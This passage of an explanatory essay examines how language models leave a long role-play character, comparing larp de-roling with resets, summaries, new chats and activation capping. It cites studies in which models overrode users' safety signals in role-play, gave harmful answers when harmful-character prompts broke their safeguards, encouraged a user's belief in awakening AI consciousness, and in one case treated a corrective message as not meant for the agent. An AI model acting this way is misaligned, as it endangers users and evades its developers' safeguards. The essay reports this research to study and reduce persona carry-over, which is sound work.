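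A contempt score can miss other traces of a role. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, what kind of drug crack is, it refused after a 102-round interview but explained after 102 rounds of practical requests. Such a refusal contains no contempt, so Ruth's judge would score it as a perfect return to the default assistant. Medical accuracy, urgency and willingness to answer therefore need separate scores.

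In one of Fraile Navarro's tests, ten agents that had lost the description of their character, Paul, answered an ordinary message without visible confusion, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly who was speaking. Ruth has the reverse problem, but a normal-looking reply would be equally weak evidence of which character the model was playing.

Nobody appears to have applied this measure to role-play, but it can be calculated from the data of a similar experiment. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven openly available models on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections. A user pressed a wrong answer with growing insistence, then asked the model to ignore all that and answer factually. On the harder collection, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.091 in a clean conversation, 0.915 under pressure and 0.750 after the reset,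 a carry-over of 0.80. For Qwen2.5 7B, the carry-over was 0.29 on the harder questions and 0.01 on the other collection, which tests common misconceptions. Carry-over varied too much between models and question collections to summarise in a single figure for language models.

### Why the control conversation must be as long

A bad answer to Ruth's medical question could come from Corvin or simply from the 200 turns before it.

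Conversation length alone sometimes affects a model's answers. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations about practical tasks, the quality of answers to general instructions eventually declined, with or without a character. In Shnaidman's experiment, length made almost no difference, and after neutral conversations the models assigned the wrong answers about the same probability as they did without any preceding conversation (a difference of −0.007). Because the effect varies, researchers have to measure it for the model and question they are studying.

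The control should be 200 turns of ordinary conversation, followed by the same medical question. If the model then scores 20 for contempt, perhaps because long chats make it more casual, 10 of the 15 points that seemed to come from Corvin would also appear without him. Replacing the fresh score with 20 gives a carry-over of (25 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.10.

The content of the control matters too. The shift that Ding and colleagues found when they compared coding sessions with filler text was about as large with shuffled sessions or sessions from unrelated projects, so real work in general was enough to cause it. If researchers compared Corvin only with filler, they could wrongly attribute to him an effect that any long story would have. A better control would be a story of the same length and mood in which the model narrates but plays no character.

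### Five ways out of the role

Most of the steps in a larper's return have a rough counterpart for a language model.

| Larp practice | Counterpart in a model | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing the end | The user says the story is over | Doubt about whether the request to play still applies | The whole transcript | One message |
| Saying one's own name | Someone restates the assistant's instructions | Uncertainty about which role comes next | The whole transcript | A little effort, and possibly stiffer replies |
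| Speaking of the character in the third person | A summary replaces the transcript | The character's own words | The plot, and any mistakes in the summary | Lost detail |
| Leaving the site | The user starts a new conversation | The whole transcript | Saved memory, standing instructions and training | Everything the user doesn't copy across |
| None (shaking out the limbs is closest) | Software alters the model's activations | Part of the internal shift away from the assistant | The whole transcript | Access to the model's internals, and a weaker character if the method stays on |

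**Ending the fiction.** Ruth can write that the story is finished and that she has a real question, but some models don't act on this. In *RoleFUZZER*, another language model acted as the players in eight-turn conversations with a villain. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode the players' safety signals in 58 and 62 per cent of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite fault, breaking character in 73 per cent, which would spoil Ruth's story but make it easier to leave. These rates don't show how often ordinary users get stuck, because the method searches for situations where a model is most likely to fail.

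If the model does stop, everything Corvin said is still in its context. In Shnaidman's experiment, asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure restored clean behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question collection. Having the user admit that the claim was wrong did no better. Shnaidman used a strict standard, counting a model as restored only if it met five conditions, including accuracy no more than one percentage point below that in a clean conversation. The result resembles that of the 1975 experiments, in which people kept their impressions after learning that the feedback was invented, although the causes may be quite different.

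Role-play may affect a model's later answers less than Shnaidman's false claims did. His users had pushed a wrong answer to the same question the model was asked afterwards, whereas Corvin has never discussed Ruth's father. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier turns largely stopped influencing later ones when a conversation jumped between topics. But Corvin is a poisoner and has probably talked a lot about weak hearts, so the change of topic is smaller for Ruth than it would be after a story about pirates.

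**Restating the assistant's instructions.** Ruth or the software can add a description of the assistant, since saying that the story is over doesn't tell the model what to do next. The evidence for this step is mixed. Shnaidman tried a system-level instruction warning that earlier messages might contain incorrect pressure, and it also succeeded in only 2 of 14 cases. Fraile Navarro had much better results restoring a lost character. Putting Paul's description back into the system prompt worked in 10 of 10 sessions, and in another 5 of 5 where the same conversation had just gone wrong without it.

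One possible reason for the difference is the amount of text. In a session that Fraile Navarro logged, the restored material was about 17,000 characters long, while Shnaidman's instruction was a brief warning. The tasks also differed, because Fraile Navarro was bringing back a character that the conversation already supported, while Ruth wants to get rid of one.

Ding and colleagues inserted two short messages with scripted replies after a long coding session. The first reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and the second showed it how to give a one-line answer. Together they took up about 78 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. On nearly all the models measured, scores for sounding like an assistant rose almost to the maximum, and the effect did not fade during the test.

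This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the test questions were about the model's preferences, and the reminder just before them included a statement that it had none. An unrelated exchange with the same structure also worked just as well for getting models to follow other formatting rules. Any brief interruption that shows the model how to answer may have some of this effect, which would still be useful for Ruth.

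Research on keeping a model in character suggests how to word the instruction to leave a role. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), general reminders and repeating the whole character description slowed the loss of a character by 22 to 38 per cent, but instructions about specific behaviours, given when the model began to drift, slowed it by 87 per cent. If this also applies to leaving a role, "you are a helpful assistant" is a poor choice because it is so general. Ruth would do better to ask for a plain medical answer, without jokes, that includes how urgent the symptom is.

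It may not matter much that she has reached turn 200. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their task levelled off, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

**Replacing the transcript with a summary.** Software can remove the character's speeches altogether, which goes further than a larper speaking of her character in the third person. A summary might say that the user and the assistant wrote a story about a poisoner called Corvin, that the story is over, and that the user mentioned her father takes a blood thinner. The last detail is worth keeping in case the model later considers suggesting aspirin for him.

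In Shnaidman's experiment, neutral summaries that left out the user's arguments restored clean behaviour in 11 of 14 cases, and rebuilding only the facts of the task did so in 12. Both worked much better than any of the verbal resets. What a summary leaves out probably matters more than how short it is, since the automatic summaries in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions barely changed how assistant-like the models sounded. Those summaries were meant to let the work continue, so nothing required them to leave out whatever had caused the shift.

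Developers already have instructions for this step, which *RoleFUZZER* and similar tests don't cover. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), a reviewer analyses the conversation, and a model then writes a replacement context from the conversation and the reviewer's notes. The assistant reads only the replacement, which should include every detail it might need to act on. After a role-play, the replacement would also have to identify which details belonged to the story. Otherwise, the assistant might treat fiction as fact and conclude, for example, that Ruth keeps arsenic at home. A model that hasn't been playing Corvin would be a sensible choice to write the replacement, in case his voice gets into it.

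**Starting a new conversation** is the most reliable way to return a model to its default identity. Deleting the earlier conversation restored clean behaviour in all 14 of Shnaidman's cases, though this is almost true by definition, since it puts the model back in the state used for comparison. His tests of partial deletion are more informative. On five of the worst-affected combinations, the probability of the wrong answer was 0.462 higher with the full history than in a clean conversation. The difference fell to 0.408 when the most insistent message was removed and to 0.278 when the two most insistent were removed. It reached about zero only when all the pressure was removed. If role-play works the same way, deleting only Corvin's nastiest speeches won't be enough.

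A new conversation leaves Corvin behind unless saved memory brings the character back. Its main drawback is that it also loses everything useful Ruth has said. Ding and colleagues found that models handled the next step of a coding task better when they could still see the earlier work, although this result weakened when they counted failed attempts as errors. The loss is small for a single medical question, because Ruth can open a new chat, type in her father's age, his symptoms and the blood thinner, and go back to Corvin later.

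Someone who can't leave the conversation can instead add trusted information about the question. When Shnaidman did this while keeping the entire history, average accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent. This was a best case, since he built the information from the benchmark's own answers. Ruth could paste in a page about chest pain from a national health service, which might keep the facts right even if some of Corvin's manner remained.

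**Altering the activations.** Activation capping, which stops a model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant's, could also serve as an exit if the software switched it on when the story ended. This use is only a proposal. Lu and colleagues tested capping while models were playing harmful characters or drifting, but not as a way to leave a role.

Capping may also not restore the whole assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant lies at the very edge of the main dimension along which characters differ, but somewhere in the middle of the others, which include contrasts such as empathetic and blunt. Capping controls only one direction, so it could in principle return the model to the assistant's usual position along that direction but leave it too blunt for someone worried about her father.

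### Is there an assistant to return to?

When Karin stops playing the Duke, she goes back to being the chemistry teacher she was before the larp. People agree less about what a model goes back to.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, compares Claude to an actor. Claude can take on other voices and personas, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant, as an actor's do. On this view, the assistant is playing Corvin and keeps its own values throughout. The constitution describes Anthropic's aim, so it isn't evidence that any model has achieved it.

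Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued instead in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is always playing a role, with no authentic voice behind its characters. The assistant would then be a role too, and leaving Corvin would mean switching roles. In 2025, the writer Nostalgebraist made a related argument, summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that developers never fully defined the assistant, so models fill in this fictional character with patterns from their training. If so, the assistant may differ somewhat between conversations, and even a new chat doesn't show a single true version.

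The two views make different predictions about what happens during the role-play. If a model is like an actor with constant values, it can sneer at Ruth's question as Corvin but should still make sure she knows her father needs a doctor. A score for its concern for her father should be about the same in role as in a fresh conversation, so there would be no change in concern to carry over after the role-play. If the assistant is only one role among many, that concern could disappear along with the assistant's usual tone.

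*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides some evidence for the actor view. Models that gave up their historical characters' false beliefs under challenge often stayed in character, roughly as an actor might correct a fact while keeping the accent. The separation between playing a character and accepting its false beliefs was weaker after intensive character training. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of denying facts that its character would have rejected was then 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

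Lu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with constant values. Before capping, prompts that assigned a harmful character, such as an extremist, got harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question without the character. An actor who agreed to play an extremist would not normally give the audience real instructions for sabotage. But the prompts were designed to break the models' safeguards, and none of the three models was Claude. The results show that some models don't behave like Anthropic's actor, but not how closely Claude resembles that actor.

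Both views allow a practical return, in which the model answers as it would in a fresh conversation. Fraile Navarro's agents went back to calling themselves Claude unprompted, which suggests that training had made this role unusually easy to fall into. An actor who has finished a performance and a model that has taken up its most practised role could give Ruth the same reply. Measuring carry-over can't distinguish these cases or show whether the reply is good. If the model gives poor medical advice in a fresh conversation, it will give Ruth the same poor advice after a perfect return.

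### Where the analogy fails

A model has no body that needs food or sleep after a role-play, so that part of aftercare has no counterpart. Its answers can get worse in a long conversation, but a break doesn't improve them. If Ruth left the chat for a month, the model would read Corvin's last speech as though she had just received it.

A model also starts each new conversation with no larp to remember and no ordinary life that suffers by comparison. This makes leaving the role easier, but the model can't learn anything from having played Corvin. Ruth could ask it which of his qualities it would like to keep, as a de-roling facilitator would, but its answer wouldn't carry over to a new chat.

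There is no established equivalent of post-larp blues in language models. A model that has just finished a long tragedy may well write that it feels empty if someone asks, since people in its training text talk this way after such experiences. Fraile Navarro warns that asking an agent who it is does not establish subjective experience, consciousness or moral status, and the same caution applies to asking how it feels. In his own experiments, he still took the small precaution of sending a corrective message to each agent that had lost its character, instead of abandoning the session in that state. The message restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In one of the others, the agent classified the message as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and therefore not meant for it.

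The human partner also has to leave the role-play, and after 200 turns Ruth may miss Corvin. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that giving models characters can encourage users to attribute human qualities to them and to trust them more than their abilities justify. Anthropic describes a simulated conversation in which Qwen 3 32B came to encourage a user's growing belief that they were awakening an AI's consciousness. A real user could start a new chat and get a more careful answer, but would still have the belief. Nobody seems to have tested de-roling or debriefing on people after long role-play with a chatbot, although researchers have recommended de-roling for those who play harmful characters to test AI systems. The larp practices should suit Ruth better than the model, since she has a body, a memory and an ordinary life to go back to. However, she can return to Corvin at any hour, and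 there is no organiser to end the game.
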